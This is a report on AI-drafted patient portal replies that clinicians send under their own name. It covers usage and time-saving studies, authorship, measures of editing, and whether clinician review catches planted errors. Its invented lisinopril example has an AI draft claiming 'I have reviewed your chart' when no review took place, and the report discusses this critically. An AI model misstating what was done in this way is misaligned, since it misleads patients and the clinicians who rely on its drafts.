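# Disclosure when clinicians send AI-drafted messages under their own name

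## How an AI-drafted reply reaches a patient

When a patient messages a doctor online, software may now write the first version of the reply, called the *AI draft*. A licensed professional, the *sending clinician*, reads the draft and sends it under their own name, with or without changes. The decision to send it is called *approval*. *Disclosure* means telling patients that AI helped write the message. Some health systems add a line to the message saying so, and others don't. The debate over whether clinicians owe patients disclosure draws on older questions about authorship, honesty, blame and the duty to inform.

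Patients and clinicians exchange messages through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to the medical record. Patients use it between visits to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results. A patient's message, called a *portal message*, arrives in an inbox in the clinician's record software. Nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, makes the dominant portal, MyChart.

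Federal policy and then the pandemic increased the number of messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the first increase to the HITECH Act, a US law whose rules made secure messaging the standard for contact between patients and clinicians. COVID-19 then raised volume by 157% over pre-pandemic levels, according to Hu and colleagues, and volume has stayed high since. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to a JAMA study covered in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Office visits also rose, so the messages seem to have added to visits rather than replaced them.

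Physicians at UC San Diego receive about 200 messages a week, according to UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*. The chief medical information officer at NYU Langone, a New York health system, has written that more than 150 a day is not uncommon, though that figure covers the whole inbox and may include more than patients' questions. Physicians do much of the answering after hours. Health systems have tried sorting messages by team, using stock replies and charging fees, and the US Medicare agency created billing codes for some replies that take more than five minutes. More recently, health systems have begun using AI to draft replies.

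A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It takes a prompt, which consists of an instruction and some material to work from, and builds a reply by repeating that prediction.

### The path of one reply

The rest of this report uses an invented case as its example. A woman began taking lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, three weeks ago and now has a dry cough. She describes the cough in a message through the patient portal and asks whether she should stop taking the pills.

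The software processes the invented patient's message before a person sees it. In a pilot at Stanford Health Care in the summer of 2023, one model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) first sorted messages into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. Hers would count as a medication question. Stanford's system skipped messages that were not in English, had attachments or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. Because of these exclusions and technical failures, a quarter of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered had no draft.

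The category determined the prompt, which contained the patient's message, the note from the last clinic visit, and a few items from the record such as name, age, department and allergies. A second model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft using only this small part of the record. Guo and colleagues found that including the clinician's most recent assessment and plan was one of the changes associated with better drafts. In the example, the last note presumably records the new prescription, but a reaction to a similar drug ten years ago might not appear anywhere in the prompt.

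Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* that drafts at UC San Diego typically appeared less than a minute after the patient's message. If no draft appeared within four minutes, the physician saw only the message.

For the woman with the cough, the draft reads: "I'm sorry to hear this. I have reviewed your chart. A dry cough is a known side effect of lisinopril. Please do not stop taking it without a visit." The statement about the drug is correct and the advice sounds prudent, but the draft contains no question about swelling of the face or lips. Lisinopril occasionally causes such swelling, which can block the airway. A patient with this swelling needs emergency care and must not take another dose, so advising her to keep taking the pills until a visit would be dangerous. The model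 may also have produced the words "I have reviewed your chart" before any clinician had opened the message or the chart.

The clinician now sees the patient's message with the draft beneath it and two buttons, one to start with the draft and one to start a blank reply. NYU Langone's version also kept the ordinary reply window. Choosing the draft opens it as editable text. The clinician in the example might add the missing question, delete the sentence about the chart, rewrite everything or change nothing. In live trials, clinicians nearly always changed something. When the clinician presses send, the reply goes out under the clinician's name. UC San Diego automatically adds a line about AI at the end.

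### Spread since 2023

UC San Diego Health began its pilot with Epic in April 2023, and Stanford followed in July. The records that researchers later analysed at NYU Langone start in October. The best-known national count, now dated, comes from a September 2024 New York Times article by Teddy Rosenbluth, quoted by Jeanne Pinder of the site ClearHealthCosts. Rosenbluth reported that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using MyChart's drafting feature.

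More recent figures cover single institutions. Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York turned on Epic's tool across the organisation in December 2024, and a study of its effects covers 1,542 clinicians, with data up to May 2025. Earlier pilots usually involved a few dozen volunteers or a couple of departments. The number of users is now probably well above 15,000, because rollouts on this scale came after the Times's count.

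Most studies count a draft as used when the clinician clicks the button to start with it, and by that measure clinicians who have the tool don't use most drafts. Hu and colleagues list a trial with 21,323 drafts in which the rate was 12%, and another in which it rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. By the time of the higher figure, the second trial had added 17 nurses to its 27 physicians, so the rise may be due as much to the change in who was answering as to any improvement in the drafts.

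Stanford's pilot had similar results. Over five weeks, its 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. Physicians and advanced practitioners (such as nurse practitioners) in primary care used 15%, while clinical pharmacists used 44%. The 20% figure is an average of each clinician's rate, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered five hundred. Of all the drafts available, clinicians used about 14%.

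The longest of these early records comes from NYU Langone. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzes the logs of 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024, covering more than 55,000 patient messages. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to about 20% as the team refined the prompts, and was 19.4% overall. Clinicians preferred short drafts with more information, though physicians tended to favor brevity while support staff tended to favor warmth.

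These rates all come from the early years of the tools, and the Stanford pilot ran on models that are several generations old. Better models may have increased use since then. But clinicians sometimes pass over a draft for reasons that have little to do with the model's quality. For example, a physician who would answer a refill request with "Yes, I will send!" gains nothing from a well-written letter.

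### Whether drafts save time

The trial at UC San Diego had the strongest design of the early studies. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and added a comparison group of 70 physicians who had not volunteered. They used the record system's logs to time 10,679 replies. *Read time* ran from opening the message to starting a reply, and *reply time* ran from starting the reply to pressing send.

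With drafts available, read time rose by 21.8%, as one would expect with two texts to read, and replies were 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 16.6% to a rise of 6.2%, so the result is compatible with no change. The raw medians are another reason for caution, because in the group that waited, the median reply time fell from 71 to 64 seconds before those physicians had any drafts, then returned to 71 once they did. The trial was large enough to detect its target saving of about 20%, but it could easily have missed a small one.

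At Stanford, too, reply time barely changed. It averaged about 12 seconds longer than in the five weeks before the pilot, a difference well within chance. Yet clinicians reported much less strain. Their score for mental task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and work exhaustion fell as well. Fewer than half of the clinicians (73 of 162) completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and people trying a new tool often report feeling better for a while. I expect those weaknesses to inflate the improvement, though a drop this large is hard to attribute to them entirely.

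Clinicians who started with the AI draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But clinicians chose which drafts to use, and they may have picked messages that were quick to answer anyway.

Unused drafts also take time to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the NYU paper's estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. If a clinician writing 100 replies uses 19 of the drafts and saves 24 seconds on each, the total saving is about seven and a half minutes. Glancing at each of the other 81 drafts for six seconds would cancel that saving. The NYU system also produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody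 answered.

The largest study, from Columbia, appeared in JAMA Network Open in late 2026. According to *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), researchers analysed 983,154 first responses to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Overall turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the rollout, but turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reported the same pattern on November 3.

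Both numbers can be right. If clinicians use drafts mainly for easy messages, replies that start from a draft will look fast even when the draft helps little, while the extra reading slows down everything else. Something unrelated to the tool, such as a busier winter, could also have raised the overall figure. An observational study at one centre cannot show which of these happened, so the 29.5% is a poor guide to what a clinic would save by making everyone use the drafts.

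The tool also did not reduce the share of replies that clinicians sent after hours. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft was associated with a share of evening replies 3.67 percentage points lower. For messages that arrived outside working hours, the share was 4.52 points higher, perhaps because clinicians are more tempted to answer from home when a draft is ready. These results changed with the definition of working hours, so they deserve less weight than the turnaround figures.

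How long a draft takes to fix depends on what is wrong with it. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while changes to scheduling took the most in total because they were so frequent. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Preum, 2026) compares model drafts with clinicians' responses to estimate this editing load. Physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). In the lisinopril case, deleting the sentence about the chart takes a second, but noticing that the draft lacks a question about swelling takes clinical thought, and a busy reader may not notice.

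Clinicians report relief although the logs record little time saved, probably because correcting a paragraph can be less tiring than composing one, even when it takes just as long. Tai-Seale, who led the UC San Diego study, has described drafts as a cure for writer's block, and a physician in the trial liked the "empathic tone" because it made sending the message feel better. At UC San Diego, replies also got longer while the time to write them stayed about the same, so clinicians may have used any time they saved to write more to patients.

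Part of the gap between the logs and the surveys may come from how each measures time. Logs record the seconds between clicks, whether the clinician is typing or talking to a nurse. Surveys depend on memory, and a draft that helped is easier to remember than the many that were skimmed and ignored.

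## Who wrote the message

The woman with the cough sees one name on the reply and will probably assume that this person wrote it. Writing a message normally includes deciding what to tell the reader, choosing the words and taking responsibility for the result. With an AI draft, the model may supply every word while the clinician takes responsibility for them, so who wrote the message depends on which part of writing is meant.

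### Goffman's three roles

In *Footing* (1979), an essay mainly about conversation, the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the idea of a "speaker", which he thought too crude, into three roles. The *animator* delivers the words, as a "talking machine". The *author* is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words used to express them. The *principal* is the person "whose position is established by the words that are spoken", whose beliefs the words express and who is committed to them.

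In Goffman's example of a simultaneously translated speech, the interpreter is the animator, the politician is the principal, and the author may be a speechwriter who isn't in the room. Goffman added that a principal usually speaks in some capacity, such as that of an office holder. The sending clinician likewise speaks as the patient's doctor or nurse, not as a private person.

In a portal message, the clinician animates the words by pressing send, and the software displays them. The animator's role is the same whoever composed the text, so the interesting cases concern the author and the principal. Being the author is a job, and the model has done that job when its draft goes out unchanged, even though Goffman wrote of authors as people and a language model may have no sentiments to select.

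### Four versions of the lisinopril reply

If the clinician sends the draft about the cough without reading it, the clinician has authored nothing, because the model produced both the content and the wording. The clinician is still the principal, but only in the sense that the reply commits the clinician to a position. The patient will treat the advice as her doctor's, and the medical record will show it under the clinician's name. The reply doesn't express the clinician's beliefs, because the clinician doesn't know what it says. Similarly, people who sign a contract unread are bound by terms they have never considered.

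A clinician who reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it unchanged believes what it says and is therefore the principal in the full sense, but the words are still the model's. The clinician's agreement can be sincere and still be a smaller contribution than deciding what to advise. A clinician who would never have thought to write "Please do not stop taking it without a visit" may find the sentence reasonable once it is on the screen. One could argue that approving the content amounts to selecting it, which would make the clinician a part author, just as people who buy a sympathy card choose its sentiments without writing a line. But the card buyer chooses from dozens of cards, while the clinician sees one draft and the option of a blank page.

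In another version, the clinician keeps the expression of sympathy and the sentence about the side effect, which make up 15 of the draft's 29 words. The clinician deletes the claim about the chart and replaces the final instruction: "Do you have any swelling of your face or lips? If so, call 911 and do not take another dose. If not, stop the pills today and I will send a different one." This reply has *blended authorship*, meaning its wording comes partly from a person and partly from a machine, although the clinician wrote everything the patient has to act on.

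The clinician could also type notes and have the model turn them into a courteous message. The notes might read "ACE cough. Ask re swelling, if yes ER. If no, stop, switch to losartan." (Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that often causes coughing, and losartan is an alternative that rarely does.) Goffman defines the author as whoever chose both the sentiments and the words, so his definition gives no single answer here. The clinician decided what to tell the patient, but the model phrased it. Many people would say that the clinician wrote this message, even if almost none of the wording is the clinician's. The opening "I'm sorry to hear this" is an exception, because the model added it to notes that contained no sympathy.

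The clinician is the principal of all four replies but is not the sole author of any of them. In the half-rewritten reply and the one from notes, the clinician at least wrote or chose the medical content. The name on a message therefore identifies its principal fairly reliably, but its author much less so.

### Older kinds of ghostwriting

*Ghostwriting* is writing a text that another person presents as their own. It was common in medicine and politics long before language models, and people who see nothing new in AI drafts often cite it. How well the older cases support this view depends on what readers expect, whether anyone can question the drafter, what the signer contributed, and whether the text describes the signer's own acts and feelings.

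The closest human parallel to the software is a nurse who drafts replies in a doctor's name. Both read the patient's message and write a reply for the doctor to review. Many patients also know that a doctor's office has staff who handle messages. But if the doctor asks why a draft leaves out swelling, the nurse can explain their reasoning or admit that they forgot. A model asked the same question generates new text, which may sound like a reason without being the cause of the omission. A nurse who writes "I have reviewed your chart" can also find out whether the doctor did.

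Clinicians also keep stored phrases, which they insert by typing a short code. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, when UC San Diego's AI governance committee debated whether to tell patients about AI drafts, members pointed out that clinicians already used other documentation shortcuts. The committee still decided in favour of disclosure. The comparison has some force, because a clinician can insert a stored phrase containing "I have reviewed your results" without having reviewed anything. But the clinician has picked the phrase for this patient and knows what it contains, because it is the same every time. An AI draft is new text for each message, so a clinician who has read earlier drafts carefully still has to read this one to know what it contains.

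Speechwriting separates the author from the principal more openly. Most listeners know that a president has speechwriters, and they care more about the position a speech takes than about who wrote it. A speech can even describe the speaker's grief in someone else's words without causing much offence. But speechwriters usually work from conversations with the speaker, so a speech is more like the lisinopril reply written from notes than the draft that appears before the clinician has opened the message. A speech also addresses a crowd, while the patient with the cough asked her own doctor about her pills.

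The least flattering comparison is with ghostwritten journal articles. In a well-documented case, the drug company Wyeth paid a firm called DesignWrite to draft favourable articles about its hormone therapy, which academic physicians then published under their own names. Journal readers expect the named authors to have done the work, and they could not question a drafter whose role was hidden from them. The analogy fails on motive, because Wyeth wanted the physicians' reputations to lend weight to its message, whereas a health system mostly wants to clear an inbox.

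Journals responded to such cases with rules, and the best known come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author must meet all four of its criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the version for publication
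- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work

The ICMJE accepts critical review in place of drafting, so someone who wrote none of the text can still be an author. If these rules were extended to portal messages, a clinician who rewrites half the reply would qualify, as would one who supplies the notes. A clinician who reads the draft closely and changes nothing would meet the criteria for review, approval and accountability, but it is doubtful that they contributed substantially to the content. A clinician who never read the draft would fail the criteria for contribution and review, and would have given only nominal approval. The model can't be an author under the ICMJE's rules because it can't take responsibility for the work.

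These criteria exist to allocate credit and responsibility for research and were not designed for messages to patients. But they base authorship more on judgement than on wording, which suits medicine better than basing it on who typed the words.

| Source of the draft | What readers probably expect | Can anyone question the drafter? | What the signer contributes | Does the text speak of the signer's own acts and feelings? |
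|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Some help from staff | Yes | Often a decision or a standing instruction | Sometimes, and the nurse can check |
| Stored phrase | Standard wording for routine news | Often, since it is usually the clinician or a colleague | The choice of phrase | Sometimes, in words the clinician already knows |
| Speechwriter | A speechwriter, for major politicians | Yes | The positions, and often comments on drafts | Often |
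| Ghost author of an article | Work by the named authors | Not readers, who don't know the ghost exists | Sometimes little beyond a name | Yes, since the byline claims the research |
| Language model | A reply from the named clinician, unless told otherwise | Only by prompting it for new text | Anything from nothing to all the medical content | Often, without knowing whether it is true |

The last column shows where AI drafting differs most from the older practices. Human ghostwriters can also invent their client's acts and feelings, but they usually know when they are doing it. Whether an unlabeled message with invented acts or feelings deceives the patient is a separate question.

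### What clinicians change

Guo and colleagues found across the live pilots that clinicians edit nearly all the drafts they use, so most real replies are written partly by the AI and partly by the clinician. Tai-Seale and colleagues describe a reply from UC San Diego in which the physician left the draft's first paragraph alone and added details about the patient to the second. In another published example, a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain became a 59-word reply.

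Hu and colleagues noticed that the physicians in these examples kept the draft's pleasantries and changed the substance. If physicians generally do this, the sentences that sound most personal are the least likely to come from the person who signed. A patient might take the sympathy as a sign that her doctor wrote the message, when the doctor actually wrote the less friendly part about dosage.

In one Dutch example, the sympathy and the medical advice in the reply both came from the physician. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) includes an AI draft to a patient who was recovering from norovirus and had to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The physician's reply opened with "How annoying that you have had stomach flu", advised waiting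 four weeks, and explained what would happen if the test came back high.

Some edits replace the draft's reasoning entirely. Sarah Preum, who co-led the Dartmouth study, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The AI draft attributed the nausea to the drug and included advice that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician considered another cause and asked whether she could be pregnant.

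The 2026 study by Poursoltan and colleagues, which Xi summarises, separated edits to clinical interpretation from edits to scheduling. Changing the explanation of a test result counts more towards authorship than changing "come in next week" to "come in on Thursday", because the patient needed a physician for the explanation, while a receptionist could have supplied the day. Still, a scheduling edit can also contain a medical judgement. Some physicians at UC San Diego found the drafts too focused on visits, and deciding that the woman with the cough doesn't need a visit is a clinical decision.

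Small edits can matter as much as new paragraphs. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examines a related tool that drafts the doctor's note by listening to the visit. Clinicians often replaced definite statements about a diagnosis or cause with more cautious ones. Changing "lisinopril is causing your cough" to "lisinopril may be causing your cough" alters only the verb, but it commits the clinician to a weaker claim.

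Better drafts will probably leave clinicians with less to change. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo et al., 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated three draft replies to each of 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. They judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of drafts from the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

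The hospital's systems could search two sets of patient records, while Epic's worked from selected information, so access to the record may explain much of the gap. The drafts were never sent to patients, and clinicians may be less strict when rating a draft in a survey than when signing it. Yet GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are already old models. If clinicians come to read most drafts and send them unchanged, their share of authorship will shrink, but their role as principal will stay the same.

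### Measuring who wrote what

Researchers can't read thousands of drafts alongside the replies that clinicians sent, so they use software to count the words the two share. The Dutch study, at the University Medical Center Groningen, used two such measures. ROUGE-1, as the researchers interpreted it, is the share of the draft's words that remain in the sent message. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the sent message's words that also appear in the draft.

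Measuring a clinician's share of the writing by word overlap can miss changes to the medical advice. Suppose a draft reads "Take one 10 mg tablet daily". One clinician quadruples the dose by changing "10" to "40". The other five words stay the same, which is 83% of the words in both versions. Another clinician rewrites the sentence as "Keep to a single 10 mg pill each day". Only "10" and "mg" survive, which is 33% of the draft's words and 22% of the new sentence's. By this measure, the second clinician did far more of the writing but left the dose unchanged.

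Word overlap is a poor measure of authorship. It gives a dose the same weight as "the", so rewording ten lines of pleasantries lowers the score much more than correcting a single number that could harm someone. It also ignores word order, and two people answering the same question will share some words by chance. In the Dutch data, replies that clinicians started from scratch still had a median ROUGE-1 of 16% with the AI draft they had not used.

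The Dutch results are a rough guide to how much of a draft survives. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies. They chose to start from the draft in 58% of cases, a much higher rate than in the American pilots. But the researchers suspected that some had clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it, so they also counted how many replies had a BLEU-1 score of at least 10%. Only 43% of the replies that started from a draft met that threshold, or about a quarter of all 919. Among those, the median ROUGE-1 was 86%, so clinicians who kept a draft tended to keep most of it.

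The cutoff may have been too strict, because some replies that the researchers classed as mostly new probably kept a fair amount of the model's text. The median ROUGE-1 among replies below the cutoff was still 58%, which is unlikely if these clinicians had discarded nearly all of the draft. BLEU and ROUGE-1 both count single words here, and they can differ this much only when one text is far longer than the other or when the BLEU formula heavily penalises a short reply. The typical draft in this group had 50 words and the typical reply had 37.

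The Dartmouth study's measure, the *edit-F1 score*, is meant to compare content instead of words. Software splits a clinician-written reply into sentences, and a trained model checks the AI draft for matching content. Anything missing from the draft counts as something the clinician would have to add, and any unmatched content in the draft counts as something to delete.

Suppose the clinician in the lisinopril case would have written three sentences, one saying that the drug often causes a cough, one asking about swelling, and one explaining what to do in either case. The draft has four sentences, and only the one about the side effect matches. The draft contains a third of what the clinician wanted to write (its *recall*), and the clinician would keep a quarter of the draft (its *precision*). The edit-F1 score is an average of the two that leans toward the lower number, and it comes to about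 29% here. Preum treats this score as the share of editing work that the draft would save, assuming that adding and deleting take the same effort.

The study drew on about 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians from 2020 to 2024, but used around 144,000 of them for training. The main tests used 300 real patient messages and 100 partly synthetic ones, with replies from a few paid clinicians who had time to write well. On the real messages, three small models that a hospital could run itself had an average edit-F1 score of 10% without special training. Their drafts contained 26% of the clinicians' content, but only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians', mostly because the drafts included so much else.

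Training on the earlier conversations raised the score to 14%. The best systems in the study cut the expected editing by 25–26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

A looser version of the score measures only whether the draft covers the same kinds of subject as the doctor's message, such as empathy, test results or follow-up plans. The untrained models scored 58% on it. They were much better at covering the kinds of subject that belong in a doctor's message than at predicting what this doctor would write to this patient. They were especially weak at asking patients for more information, which was also the problem in the lisinopril draft.

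These scores measure hypothetical edits, because the clinicians wrote their replies without seeing the drafts. People who start from a draft often accept content they would not have written themselves. Clinicians also answer differently from one another, so a draft can differ from one doctor's reply and still be a good answer. The Dartmouth team therefore collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages to see how well one doctor's reply would serve as a draft for another. The edit-F1 score handles paraphrase better than word overlap does, but it weights every sentence equally, so "I'm sorry to hear this" counts as much as the question about swelling.

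### Whether readers can tell

Medical professionals have some ability to recognize AI-written replies, but they also suspect that AI wrote many human ones. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) showed 49 primary care professionals, about a third of them physicians, 20 patient messages with one reply each. GPT-3.5 had written ten of the replies and doctors the other ten. The participants correctly identified 73% of the GPT replies and 50% of the doctors' replies.

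Participants correctly identified 73% of the GPT replies, but they also took half of the real doctors' replies for machine text, so part of their success came from a readiness to answer "GPT". The survey contained equal numbers of each, so participants who labelled a reply as GPT's were right only about 59% of the time. In an earlier round, eight experienced primary care physicians couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

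Tone may have been one clue to who wrote a reply. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants gave the GPT replies an average of 3.57 for empathy and the doctors' replies 3.07, while accuracy scores were close. Participants who guessed well did not rate the replies significantly differently from the rest.

The study probably overstates how well a patient could recognize machine-written replies today. Its participants were professionals who knew that some of the replies came from a machine and were looking for them, and the model dates from July 2023. The GPT replies were also entirely machine-written, whereas patients usually get a mix of machine and human writing. On the other hand, a patient who has exchanged messages with the same doctor for years may notice a sudden change of style that a stranger would miss. The use of the first person doesn't help any of these readers tell who wrote a reply,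 because the researchers told the model that it was a health care provider and had it direct patients to "my" office and offer "my" help.

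## What a clinician's approval is worth

Patients usually can't tell how much of a message AI wrote, so they rely on the clinician who approved it. Regulators also rely on clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it, according to a May 2026 article in the BMJ. California's rule on telling patients about AI doesn't apply to messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed. Yet approval takes one click, and the patient receives the same message whether the clinician thought about it for two minutes or never read it.

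### What approval has to involve

People who write a reply from scratch can't avoid reading it, and they have to decide what it should say. People who approve a draft can skip both steps. For approval to make the message the clinician's own, the clinician should meet five conditions:

- reading the whole draft, including the pleasantries
- having enough of the record, and knowing enough medicine, to judge it
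- forming a view of what this patient should hear that doesn't simply come from the draft
- having the time to change the draft and being free to do so
- meaning to stand behind the result, and being ready to defend it if the patient phones the next day

Each of these can fail on its own. In the lisinopril case, a clinician who skims may miss the sentence "I have reviewed your chart". A careful reader who doesn't know that the drug can cause swelling has no reason to ask about it. Another may know this but, having just read that a cough is a known side effect, think only about the cough. And one who does think of swelling may have forty messages left, decide that swelling is rare, and send the draft.

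The conditions can be met to different degrees, and they matter more as the stakes rise. A clinician doesn't need to form an independent view to approve a message confirming that the clinic opens at eight.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the most direct test of approval in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician edited AI-drafted replies to 18 simulated patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

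Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

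Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five noticed that a draft had missed ketoacidosis. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and one physician caught all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the message and still left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the message, although hospitals can count edits more easily than anything else.

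Of the 20 physicians, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use. Surveys that find clinicians satisfied are common in this field, and this one shows that their satisfaction reveals little about whether they are catching errors.

Thirteen of the 20 physicians missed an error, but with so small a sample, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Physicians may also take less care when no real patient can come to harm, though a real inbox brings interruptions that a simulation may lack. The researchers planted the errors, so the study can't show how often real drafts contain them. No comparison group answered the same messages from scratch, so some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. Still, even a 43% miss rate would be poor for a safeguard that regulators rely on.

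### Reading the draft and being able to judge it

Biro's results don't show which physicians skimmed the faulty drafts and which read every word but missed the errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, recorded how long doctors spent on each answer. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could change a draft only by giving the model instructions.

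The surgeons who could edit directly changed 34 of the 144 drafts. Their average times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone. The drafts were around 60 words long, so 21 seconds is enough to read the question and the answer but leaves little time to check anything. These were general questions, not questions about a particular patient. With a real message, the clinician may also need to open the record, and a fluent draft gives them little reason to do so. If the draft begins "I have reviewed your chart", the clinician might even feel that they have already checked it.

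Even clinicians with the full record disagree about whether a draft is right. In the Mayo Clinic comparison of three drafting systems, Cao and colleagues measured how far six clinicians' ratings agreed, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.61 on whether a draft was empathetic but only 0.25 on whether it was correct. The low figure for correctness may be partly statistical, because the measure falls when most drafts get similar ratings. Still, it suggests that one clinician's approval is a less certain sign of correctness than a patient would suppose.

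More knowledge helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Rating an image on a fixed scale is a narrower task than answering a patient, but these specialists were doing the work they had trained for.

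### Forming an independent view

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors it can cause. Clinicians may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or they may fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

*Anchoring* is broader, because the first answer people see pulls their later judgement towards it, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. An anchored clinician may check the draft carefully and still change it too little. Without a draft, the clinician in the lisinopril case might have stopped the drug the same day. After reading "Please do not stop taking it without a visit", the clinician might change the reply to offer a visit this week and feel they had reviewed it properly.

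*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an early study of AI-drafted messages, found signs of both. The experiment took place in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients and their questions, an oncologist corrected these for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted replies. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages in their usual way, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they found them fit to send.

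The oncologists also judged what might happen if a patient received each draft unedited. In 11 of their 156 assessments (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Two oncologists assessed some of the same drafts, so the 11 assessments may concern fewer than 11 drafts. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was, and relatively few got the medicine itself wrong. These percentages are historical and shouldn't be taken as the error rate of current drafts.

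The effect of editing on the replies is probably of more lasting interest. The oncologists' unaided replies averaged 34 words. When they edited drafts, they trimmed about nine words on average, from 169 to 160. Chen and colleagues sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. The content of the edited replies differed sharply from that of the unaided ones but not detectably from that of the drafts. Two oncologists answering the same message unaided barely agreed on what to include, scoring 0.10 on the same kind of scale as the Mayo ratings. With drafts, agreement rose to 0.52.

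GPT-4's drafts contained more explanation than the unaided replies and more advice on what to do if things got worse, which a busy oncologist might gladly include without having to write it. But the drafts were also less likely to tell patients to come in. The researchers concluded that physicians might be adopting the model's assessment when they meant only to use its wording. If two doctors agree because both started from the same text, their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right than if they had reached the same answer separately.

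Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions available to half the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy and the other group 84.9%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping one group rather than wrong ones misleading the other.

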